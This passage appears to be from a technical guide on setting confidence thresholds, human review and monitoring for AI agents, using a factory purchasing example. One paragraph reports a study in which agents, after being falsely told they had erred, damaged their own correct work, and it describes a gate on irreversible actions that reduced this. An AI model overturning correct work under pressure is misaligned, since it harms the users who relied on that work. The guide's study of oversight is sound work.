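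A limit on the average error rate can let through cases that would be cheaper to review. Suppose 60 orders have a score of 0.99 and 40 have a score of 0.93. If the factory sends all 100, it can expect 3.4 errors, well within a 5% limit, because the 60 higher-scoring orders bring the average down. Yet each of the other 40 has an expected loss of 35 euros, and a perfect reviewer would cost 25. A floor based on costs applies to each order separately, so those 40 would go to review.

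### Allowing for the reviewer's weak spots

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as equally useful in every case, whereas learning to defer also models where the reviewer goes wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanoma without pigment. Ordinary rejection would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is always the same.

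*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if errors cost the same whoever makes them and asking the expert is free, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding the price of a review gives the factory's formula again, but with a separate e for each kind of case.

Suppose the reviewer gets 1% of plain pages wrong and 20% of complicated ones. The floors are then 0.94 for plain pages and 0.75 for complicated ones. The agent's 0.79 on complicated pages is above the floor, so sending these orders is cheaper than reviewing them, at an expected cost of 105 euros against 125. Both costs are very high, and a phone call to the supplier would probably be better than either option.

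Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. A model with limited capacity can then concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong instead of duplicating the expert's strengths. The factory can't retrain its commercial model, but it can record how often reviewed orders turn out wrong and set a floor for each kind of page.

The same idea applies in the middle of a task. Lin and colleagues argue that what matters most when an agent is struggling is whether intervening would change the outcome, which is different from how likely the agent is to fail. A person adds little to a task that will fail either way, such as one that needs a part no longer made. The reviewer's error rate may also depend on the floor. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, points out that human attention is finite and that every escalation uses some of it.

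### Fixed rules instead of confidence

Some researchers and designers would rather not base the decision on confidence at all. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that confidently chooses a path based on a false map of the free space around it. Its confidence reflects its internal computation and can't guarantee that the action is permitted or safe. Educative's *Defining failure boundaries and when to abstain*, a commercial course, tells developers to set the boundary according to how severe and how reversible an error would be. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit automation and considers reversibility the most important, because an error that someone can undo does limited harm.

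*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) provides some evidence for such rules. It studied agents that were falsely accused of error after doing a task correctly. Many then damaged their own good work. The researchers added a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Across two models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, the gate cut the rate of harmful over-correction from 42% to 12%. It didn't need a confidence score, which would have been hard to trust from an agent that had just been talked out of a correct answer.

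Fixed rules still involve difficult estimates. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system for repairing failing software services that scores each proposed action by

1 − (B/B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the action's blast radius, or how much of the system it could affect, and r is how easily someone can reverse it. Undoing a configuration change has an r of 0.90, and restarting a service has an r of 0.10. Actions that score above a threshold run automatically. This threshold is still a floor, but it is on recoverability instead of correctness, so a repair that is easy to undo can pass even if it is probably wrong. B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions considered in the same incident, so a restart's score can change when another action is added to the list, even though the restart is no riskier.

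Defenders of case-by-case decisions object that category rules ignore important differences between actions. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, compare writing to a scratch file with deleting a user's home directory. A guard that classes both as unsafe interrupts people for harmless actions, and those people may learn to approve dangerous ones without looking. More detailed categories help, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that they can make the classifier a burden to maintain.

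Judging each case is also difficult. Chen and colleagues trained a small guard model to decide whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. The strongest frontier models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, had no such training and chose correctly only 70% to 73% of the time.

The expected loss from an action is (1 − p)L, where p is the chance that the action is right and L is the harm if it is wrong. Fixed rules focus on L, while a confidence floor also takes p into account. How much this helps depends on discrimination, because a floor improves on a fixed rule only when wrong orders tend to get lower scores than right ones.

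### Why one floor is not enough

A single floor for all actions does not account for L. Suppose the factory's agent also saves draft orders and buys machines. A faulty draft costs 10 euros to fix, which is less than a review costs, so the agent should save drafts at any score. A wrong machine costs 25,000 euros, and with a perfect reviewer the floor is 0.999. If the factory used 0.95 for everything, it would pay 25 euros to review a draft scored at 0.90 and would buy a machine without review at a score of 0.96, with an expected loss of 1,000 euros.

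Several proposals make the confidence floor depend on the action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a required confidence that stays the same or rises as the action becomes more severe. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would stop a money transfer when confidence is low but let an uncertain summary go ahead with a warning, because a summary is easy to correct.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the effect of different stakes in a guessing game that awarded 1 point for the right animal and 10 for the right medical diagnosis. Their agent asked a question only if the expected gain exceeded the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best single confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models were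 GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

Even for a single action, the right floor depends on what kind of error is likely. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives floors for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Derner chose the penalties, which are 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, 3 for carrying out an impossible one and 1 for asking about a clear one.

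| If the instruction isn't clear, it is | Carry it out if the chance that it is clear is above |
|---|---|
| Impossible | 2/3 (0.67) |
| Ambiguous | 5/6 (0.83) |
| Unsafe | 18/19 (0.95) |

A single score for whether an instruction is clear can't distinguish a risk of ambiguity from a risk of harm. If there is a 90% chance that the instruction is clear, the robot should act when the remaining 10% is a risk of ambiguity, but it should ask when the 10% is a risk of harm.

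Derner tested this gate with three small models on written instructions. In household tasks, the average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, and the gate let through none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In new settings, its loss was significantly lower in only about half the comparisons. A version that relied only on agreement among ten sampled answers gave the same calibrated score to every case in which all ten agreed. For two of the six model set-ups, that score was too low, so the robot never carried out a clear instruction.

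### Combining a review list with a floor

The factory can use fixed rules for some actions and confidence for the rest, as long as it applies the rules first. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that denies anything policy forbids, however confident the agent is. The software requires explicit confirmation for high-risk actions and lets an action run immediately only if it is low-risk and the agent's confidence is high.

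The factory might never allow the agent to change a supplier's bank details. A mandatory-review list could cover first orders from new suppliers and all orders for machines. Every other order would have its own floor, 1 − e − 25/L, where L is the cost of getting that order wrong. The software would recheck an ageing order when that is the cheapest option, and escalate it if the terms have lapsed or the recheck fails.

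The list is useful where the records can't support a floor. To show with 95% confidence that the agent is right at least 99.9% of the time, the factory would need about 3,000 checked orders with no errors. It has 800 claims, all from plain pages and none about machines, and 8 of them are wrong. Until the factory has better evidence, no score for a machine order can justify skipping review.

Mandatory review also has to be accurate. If 2% of reviewed orders still turn out wrong, the floor can't rise above 0.98, however much is at stake. On cost alone, an agent that is right 99% of the time should then buy the machine without asking. If the factory had two people check each order independently, and this cost 50 euros and left one order in 1,000 wrong, the floor would be 1 − 0.001 − 50/25,000, or 0.997, and the same agent would have to ask.

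## Keeping the score accurate after deployment

A floor of 0.95 protects the factory only while the agent's scores stay accurate. The factory's records showed that the agent read about 99% of plain pages correctly, but that figure applies only to the model, instructions, tools and suppliers in use at the time. If any of these changes, a score of 0.99 may no longer mean 99% accuracy, even for a page the agent read a minute ago.

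### How calibration drifts

The simplest reason a score becomes inaccurate is that the mix of cases changes. When 80% of the pages are plain and 20% are complicated, a single corrected score of 0.95 is right on average. If the factory takes on new suppliers and half the pages become complicated, average accuracy falls to 0.89, even though the agent reads each kind of page as well as before. Separate scores for the two kinds would stay accurate, but they would not help with a third kind for which the factory has no records.

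A change in the model is harder to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models without renaming them, and that an update can change behaviour on tasks very different from the one that prompted it.

Several recent tests of such changes use conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer takes cases with known answers, measures how likely the model rated each right answer, and picks a cutoff that 90% of them meet. For a new question, the set contains every option that meets the cutoff. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, should be about 90% if the new cases resemble the old ones and the model hasn't changed.

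Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, trained five open models on one task after another and kept the original cutoffs. On average, coverage fell by about 21 percentage points and accuracy by only 5. In one extreme case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy changed by no more than three points, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have noticed almost nothing. The comparison with accuracy is not always meaningful, though. On one three-answer task, a smaller model's coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after a single round of unrelated training, but its accuracy was no better than guessing to begin with, at 0.30.

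The remedy was to set the cutoff again with the updated model. The table shows how much coverage Llama-3 8B still lost on a mixed sequence of tasks under each approach.

| Cutoff | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Original, never updated | 33.1 |
| New, from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| New, one for all tasks together | 5.6 |
| New, one per task from 200 cases each | 1.8 |
| New, one per task from 1,000 cases each | 1.1 |

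Like the factory's single score of 0.95, a shared cutoff can be right on average and wrong for each task.

Calibration can fail even if nobody retrains the model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, changing only the numerical precision of their weights and the temperature, which makes their probabilities more or less extreme. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, average coverage was 0.90 when the settings matched those used for calibration and 0.64 when they didn't. On a dataset of phone commands, the average stayed within a few points of the target. The size of the effect is hard to predict, so a developer has to measure it.

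To do so, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and running it again whenever the provider, model version, precision or decoding settings change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, adds a set of fresh cases that differ from the old ones, and a simple measure of change:

D = P(old and new versions choose different types of outcome)

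The types include answering, abstaining and escalating. Suppose the factory runs 500 old orders through a new version, and 30 of them switch between "send" and "review". D is then 0.06, and a person should check those 30 orders, since some of the changes may be improvements. If both versions send an order but the new one records the wrong price, D does not count it, so the factory must also compare the new version's answers with the known ones. Models can answer differently from one run to the next, so the factory should first run the old version twice to see how much of D is noise.

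### What to record

Such tests need records, and the factory has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong. Each decision needs one entry.

| Part of the entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The claim and the kind of page | Measuring accuracy separately for each kind |
| Stated and calibrated confidence | Checking the correction and fitting a new one |
| Time and source of the evidence | Telling misreadings from lapsed terms |
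| Model version, settings, instructions and tools | Finding which change came before a rise in errors |
| Action taken and the floor at the time | Knowing which orders went out without review |
| Eventual outcome, and how the factory learned it | Measuring accuracy at all |

The third row matters because either the starting score of 0.99 or the change rate of 0.01 a day can be wrong. If the software sends 100 orders eight days after reading the pages, about 1 should be wrong because of a misreading and 8 because the terms lapsed. If 20 turn out wrong, you can check the readings against saved copies of the pages to see which number to adjust. The starting score is too high if the extra errors are misreadings, and the change rate is too low if the software read the pages correctly.

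Srivastava and Sah illustrate the value of records with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it, and monitors its calibration. The other has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model. That hospital would also notice sooner if the model's accuracy fell below 94%.

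### Errors above the floor

Outcomes are hardest to get for the orders that most need checking. A person examines every order below the floor and finds out whether it is right, but orders above the floor go out without review. Some errors in these orders become obvious later, for example when the wrong part arrives, but the factory may not notice that it paid 8% too much.

Suppose the software sends 900 of 1,000 orders automatically and passes the other 100 to a reviewer, who finds 20 errors. The reviewer's results would be the same whether 9 or 90 of the automatic orders were wrong.

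De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the general problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. For example, a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back if released (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. In the factory's case, they fail because they give extra weight to reviewed orders that resemble the unreviewed ones, and no reviewed order has a score above the floor.

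The factory therefore has to audit a random sample of its automatic orders, because checking only the ones that look suspicious wouldn't show how often the rest are wrong.

If the agent's true accuracy is a, the chance that n random audits find no error is aⁿ. With an accuracy of 0.95 and 59 audits, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so 59 error-free audits support an accuracy above 95% at 95% confidence. Supporting an accuracy above 99% at the same confidence level takes 299 error-free audits, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out.

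At 25 euros each, 59 audits cost 1,475 euros and 299 cost 7,475. One error raises the first requirement from 59 audits to 93. This will happen often, since even an agent that is right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 orders. The factory also has to fix the number of audits in advance, because the calculation doesn't hold if it keeps auditing until it finds 59 correct orders in a row.

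The factory can audit a larger share of some orders than of others, as long as it records each share. Suppose it audits 45 of 900 orders with very high scores (5%) and finds 1 error, then audits 50 of another 100 orders with scores just above the floor (50%) and finds 2 errors. Each error found in the first group represents 20 errors and each in the second represents 2, so the estimate is 24 errors in 1,000 orders, or 2.4%. Dividing 3 errors by 95 audits would give 3.2%, which is too high because the factory audited a larger share of the orders where errors were more common.

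Measuring errors this way takes far fewer audits than removing them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies audits meant to keep the error rate below a limit α. Its baseline method audits each decision at random with probability 1 − α. This works even if the AI is always wrong, but a limit of 5% means auditing 95% of the decisions. The paper's own methods use confidence to avoid some of these audits.

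### Moving averages of past accuracy

Audit results also go out of date. If the factory averages everything since the first order, a thousand good results from last year can hide a bad month. A moving average gives recent outcomes more weight:

new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a correct order and 0 for a wrong one. If the forgetting factor λ is 0.99, each new outcome has a weight of 1%, and the weight of an old one halves every 69 audits.

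The next table starts from a moving average of 0.99. The second column shows the average after one error. The last column shows how many audits it takes, on average, for the moving average to fall to 0.95 if the agent's true accuracy suddenly drops to 0.89.

| Forgetting factor | Average after one error | Usual random variation (standard deviation) | Audits until the drop shows |
|---|---|---|---|
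| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.016 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 51 |
| 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 256 |

With the lowest factor, a single error takes the average below 0.95, so an agent that is right 99% of the time would set off a false alarm about once in every 100 audits. With the highest, it takes 256 audits to detect that the error rate has risen from 1% to 11%. If the factory audits one order in ten, more than 2,500 orders go out before then. No factor avoids both problems. To detect a change sooner without more false alarms, the factory has to audit more orders.

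Accuracy can fall while the scores stay calibrated. If orders become harder and the agent's scores fall along with its accuracy, the floor still works. The factory should therefore also keep a moving average of the score minus the outcome, which stays near zero while the scores are accurate.

### Adjusting a cutoff after every outcome

Instead of waiting for an alarm, software can adjust its cutoff after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets. Let α be the share of sets that may miss the right answer, say 0.1. The software builds each set for a working level αₜ, which starts at α and then changes by

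αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles only when one set in ten misses.

Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

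(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

whatever happens to the data. The reason is that the working level can't wander off. Once it drops below 0, the sets contain every possible answer and cannot miss, so it rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. Since each miss and each hit moves the level by a fixed amount, a level that stays within bounds means that misses and hits must nearly balance.

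With these numbers the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, it guarantees only that between 0% and 28% of the sets missed, and after 10,000, between 8% and 12%. In practice the method usually does better. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks, and its miss rate stayed close to the target on all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, where a fixed level failed badly.

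The step size γ involves the same trade-off as the forgetting factor, since a larger γ reacts faster but makes the level jump around. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès describe DtACI, a version that adapts to changes in how fast the data shift.

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared such methods on streams of prompts that changed abruptly. The software predicts an upper limit for the risk of each output, and the limit should hold 90% of the time. The table gives results for the paper's artificial streams.

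| Method | Limit held | Failures just after a change | Failures in the worst 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 33% | 80% | 99% |
| Limit from recent cases only | 85% | 31% | 52% |
| Recent cases plus the update rule | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| DtACI | 91% | 8% | 16% |

Most of the improvement came from the update rule, and giving extra weight to similar past prompts added little. On real outputs from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changes in the prompts did less harm. A fixed limit on the toxicity of its text held 87% of the time, and the adaptive methods reached their target of 90%.

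Yet an average of 90% allowed stretches in which the failure rate was twice the target, because the guarantee covers the whole stream and not each decision. In principle, software could meet a 90% target by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Opoku and Banahene found a milder version of this problem on MMLU, where a small Qwen model answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. The limits held as often as they should, but they were so high that the rule would have triggered intervention on at least 99.9% of the questions.

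Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, tested a related method with GPT-5.4. Their software either answers or abstains, and learns only from a thumbs up or down on the answers it gives. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among those answers. In streams that mixed two sets of questions, the error rate was 5% to 7% on the easier set and 16% to 21% on the harder one. The overall rate stayed below 10% when most questions were easy, but reached as much as 14% when four fifths were hard. A smaller model gave the thumbs up or down, and in a check its ratings differed from people's on about 8% of answers, which is a lot of noise for a 10% target.

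An adaptive cutoff would be a useful alarm for the factory, but a poor substitute for its floor of 0.95. That floor comes from the costs of errors and reviews, which don't change when the agent gets worse. The meaning of the score has changed, so the factory should correct the score and keep the same floor.

### Scores that change an agent's permissions

Some designs use an agent's track record to decide what it may do. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes four tiers. A new agent can only read and list. As its record improves, it moves to a second tier, where it may write, with a person approving high-risk actions, and then to a third, where it may execute and modify. In the top tier it has full access, and people audit its actions only afterwards.

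An agent's tier depends on a score from 0 to 100, calculated over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. An agent is promoted only if its score stays above the threshold for the whole window, but it is demoted immediately if safety drops below a separate minimum. Demoting faster than promoting makes sense when wrongly trusting an agent does more harm than wrongly restricting it.

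The average is a weaker safeguard because high marks on other measures can offset low accuracy. The top tier starts at 91, and promotion into it requires 96. An agent with full marks for everything else reaches 96 with an accuracy of 84%, and keeps full access until its accuracy falls below 64%. AWS offers the weights only as a starting template, so a factory that needs correct orders would give accuracy its own minimum too. The window is also short, since even 50 actions without an error support only an accuracy above 94%.

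AWS's design also lowers the safety score when people reject the agent's proposals. In the top tier nobody approves actions beforehand, so this signal disappears when the agent can do the most damage. To replace some of the lost information, the software mixes test cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of the agent's work. The factory could plant a supplier page with a tricky discount table, though planted cases only test for problems that somebody has thought of.

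*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a similar scheme. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the IETF without its endorsement. An agent starts at 0.5 on each of five scores, which measure things like whether it reaches its goals and whether it asks for help at the right moments. Without new evidence, each score moves back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 to 60 days. The system can recommend giving the agent more authority after at least 20 sessions, but a person must approve it.

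One of the five scores compares the agent's stated confidence with whether the policy software permitted the action. If the purchasing agent states 0.99 confidence in an order for the wrong part, and the order is within budget, the software permits it and the agent's score goes up. The score therefore measures whether the agent can predict what the rules permit. To measure calibration, it would have to compare the agent's confidence with the outcome of the order.

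The evidence for promotion can also be limited. In Sato's worked example, an agent is recommended for more authority after reaching its goal in 26 of 30 sessions (87%), but the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

### Rare cases and model updates

A good record is also weak evidence about cases that are rare in it. Suppose the agent places 995 correct orders for ordinary parts and 5 wrong orders for machines. Its accuracy is 99.5%, although it has never bought a machine correctly. A random audit of one order in ten has a 59% chance of missing all five machine orders. Even if all five had been right, they would be evidence only that the agent's accuracy on machines is above 55%. Sato recommends separate records for different kinds of task where their demands differ. The factory should do the same, and keep machines on its mandatory-review list until the agent's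 record on them is long enough.

Time is a poor guide to when a record stops being valid. If a model sits idle for 45 days and nobody changes it, it reads a plain page as well as before, unless the pages have changed, but Sato's scheme would move its scores about halfway back to 0.5. An update can change the model overnight, and Sato's draft has no rule for that because it attaches the record to the agent's identity. Pelto (2026) notes in another individual draft, *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, that an agent's credentials stay valid when someone replaces the model behind them.

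A model update should reset everything that depends on the model: its accuracy on each kind of page, the correction from stated to calibrated confidence, and any permissions the agent earned. The rate at which suppliers' terms change and the reviewer's error rate don't need to be reset. When a supplier launches a new website, new evidence is needed only for that supplier's pages.

The factory can keep the old accuracy record at reduced weight, since the new version probably resembles the old one. The old model was right on 792 of 800 plain pages. Suppose the new one is right on 90 of the first 100. With the old record at full weight, the combined estimate is 882/900, or 0.98, and orders keep going out. If each old page counts for a tenth of a new one, the estimate is (79.2 + 90)/(80 + 100), or 0.94, and the software starts sending plain-page orders to a person. The choice of a tenth is a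 judgement about how similar the two versions are.

The factory can also get much of the new evidence before the new version places any orders. If it saved copies of the 1,000 pages it checked, it can run the new model on them and compare the results with the known answers. AWS runs such tests after every change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools, and blocks the release if the agent makes a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack. The saved copies don't cover pages that suppliers have since redesigned, so the factory should audit a larger share of the new model's first live orders.

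## What happens when a decision goes to human review

On day eight, the factory's software is about to send the order for the part, but the recheck fails because the supplier's website is down. The score has fallen to 0.914, below the floor of 0.95, so the software escalates the order to a buyer.

### From pause to purchase

Escalation has to stop the purchase as well as notify someone. Sill's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a product that checks agents' purchases against rules, describes a simple process in which the software saves the order, adds it to a review queue and takes no payment until an authorised person decides. An approved order then proceeds like any other. If the reviewer rejects the order or doesn't answer in time, the software never charges for it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, contrasts this kind of gate with an advisory review, where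 a reviewer can record a rejection but the action can still go ahead.

The buyer needs to see the information the agent used. AWS recommends saving the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer. Showing why the score is low would also help. The agent may have misread the page, but the score is low mainly because the terms may no longer hold, so the buyer should ask the supplier about them instead of rereading the page.

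Suppose the buyer opens the request on day ten, when the score is 0.896. If the buyer only compares the order with the agent's saved copy of the page and finds no misreading, the chance that the order is right rises to 0.905, so the factory has spent 25 euros to gain less than one percentage point. A phone call to the supplier would settle both whether the agent misread the page and whether the terms have changed since. The perfect reviewer in the earlier calculations is therefore someone who checks the current terms.

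The buyer can approve the order, reject it or change it, for example by ordering fewer parts. The software must then send exactly the order the buyer approved, because an agent that can edit it afterwards could send a different one. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes that the approver sign the exact details of the authorised action so that others can later verify what they approved.

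### Approvals can go stale

If the buyer confirms the terms by phone on day ten, the order is right at that moment. But it may have to wait for the rest of the batch, and the terms can lapse in the meantime, at a rate of 0.01 a day. Three days after the call, there is a 97% chance that they still hold. After 5.1 days the chance falls to 95%, and the order is back at the floor even though a person approved it.

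If the buyer looked only at the saved page, the information's age counts from day zero, when the agent read the page. The software should therefore record when the reviewer last checked each fact as well as when they clicked "approve".

A useful approval lists the facts it depends on. The buyer might approve 20 units of a particular part from a particular supplier, at no more than 41.20 euros each, for delivery by 14 October, if the order goes out by Friday. The approval would still be valid at a lower price, but a higher price, a later delivery date or a redesigned part would end it. The Friday deadline limits the risk from changes that the software can't detect.

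Before sending the order, the software can check these conditions against the supplier's current page. If one has failed, the order goes back to the buyer with the change marked. The second review should be quick, because the buyer only has to decide whether the new price or date is acceptable.

Advance approval works poorly for facts that change quickly, such as a stock count. The buyer can instead approve the purchase on condition that the part is in stock, and the software can check this when it places the order.

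### When nobody answers

A developer has to decide in advance what the software does if the buyer is ill, on holiday or busy with other requests. The table shows the four main options for the order on day ten.

| If nobody answers | Effect on the order | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stay paused | No purchase, and the score falls by almost 0.01 a day | The factory may run out of the part |
| Pass it to another person | A second reviewer gets the request | It adds another wait, and the second person may know less about the part |
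| Cancel | The agent has to start again with fresh terms | The factory loses its place in the supplier's delivery schedule |
| Proceed | The software buys on the old terms | The expected loss is 52 euros |

Passing the order to a second person is a sensible first step, provided they can judge it. If nobody is available, it makes sense to keep the order paused if it can wait, or to cancel it if its evidence is too old to be worth reviewing. Once the supplier's website is back online, an automatic recheck may make the review unnecessary.

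Proceeding without a reviewer's answer is the riskiest default because orders that score below the floor go out whenever reviewers are overloaded. The software escalated the order because its score was too low, and the score has fallen further during the wait. Proceeding can still be right if delay is very expensive. An expected loss of 52 euros is minor if a stopped production line costs the factory 1,000 euros an hour. But the developer should include that cost when setting the floor, so that such an order goes out at once instead of waiting for review.

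### How many decisions people can review

Suppose a larger company's agents make 1,000 decisions a day and escalate 10% of them. At five minutes each, the 100 reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than one person's working day even without breaks or other duties.

A reviewer who can spend six hours a day on the queue completes 72 reviews. The other 28 are left over each day, so after five days the backlog is 140. New requests then wait about two days, and the wait keeps growing.

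Queues become slow even before they overflow. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to decision as

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 12 an hour, the average is 20 minutes when 9 requests arrive and an hour when 11 arrive. A small increase in escalations can therefore cause a large increase in delay.

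Raising the floor can also reduce the number of errors reviewers catch. Suppose the company has two reviewers who together have 12 hours a day to check 100 escalated decisions, 20 of which are wrong. They spend about seven minutes on each decision and catch 90% of the errors, which is 18. The company then raises its floor and escalates 200 decisions a day. The extra 100 had higher scores and contain only 4 errors, so the reviewers now have 24 errors to find and 3.6 minutes for each decision. If they catch 70% of the errors, they find about 17, down from 18. The higher floor increases the number of errors caught only if the reviewers still catch more than 75% of them.

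Review can also be the main cost of running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's tokens. These shares may be very different for other agents.

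A company with too many escalations can hire more reviewers, make each review faster, or find cheaper ways to resolve the doubt. For ageing evidence, an automatic recheck is often the cheapest option. Lowering the confidence floor also shortens the queue, but it lets more errors through without review.

### Automation bias

Reviewers also make more mistakes when the software suggests the wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid, either by following its wrong advice or by missing problems it doesn't flag. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts as well as beginners had this bias and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

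*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured the effect in 27 radiologists. For each breast X-ray, they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI, then rated how suspicious the image looked. The suggested ratings were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
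|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The study tested an aid for reading images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a buyer reviewing an agent's order. The situations are similar, though, because the buyer also sees a finished proposal before forming an opinion.

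One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the agent's. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. The factory could have the buyer enter the price from the supplier's page before the software shows the agent's price. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for expensive orders.

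People who work with AI can also become worse at checking without it. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

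In Gan and Gan's model, a better automatic checker can leave an organisation less prepared for an outage. In their illustration, the best checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, so the organisation stops paying for staff to practise. When the checker fails, staff initially detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in an organisation with the weakest checker. These figures come from assumed costs and learning rates, not from a real organisation, but they still give the factory a reason to have its buyers read some supplier pages without seeing the agent's answer. It could do this as part of its random audits.

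### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention as a person handles more requests. The best-known measurements come from older systems. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The study was observational, and the easy response was to dismiss the reminder, whereas the easy response to an agent's permission request is to approve it.

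Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show fatigue. Measuring users' attention would require knowing how many of the harmful requests they approved.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in images that resembled luggage scans. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If this carries over to purchase orders, a higher floor also makes each wrong order harder to notice, because it fills the queue with correct ones. In the capacity example, the share of errors in the queue fell from 20% to 12%.

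### Whether to show the agent's confidence

A confidence score might direct a reviewer to doubtful cases, or it might lead them to accept a wrong answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict a person's income level with a model's help. Participants who were shown the model's confidence followed the model more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Knowing that the model's confidence is low helps only if the reviewer has a better answer, and cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

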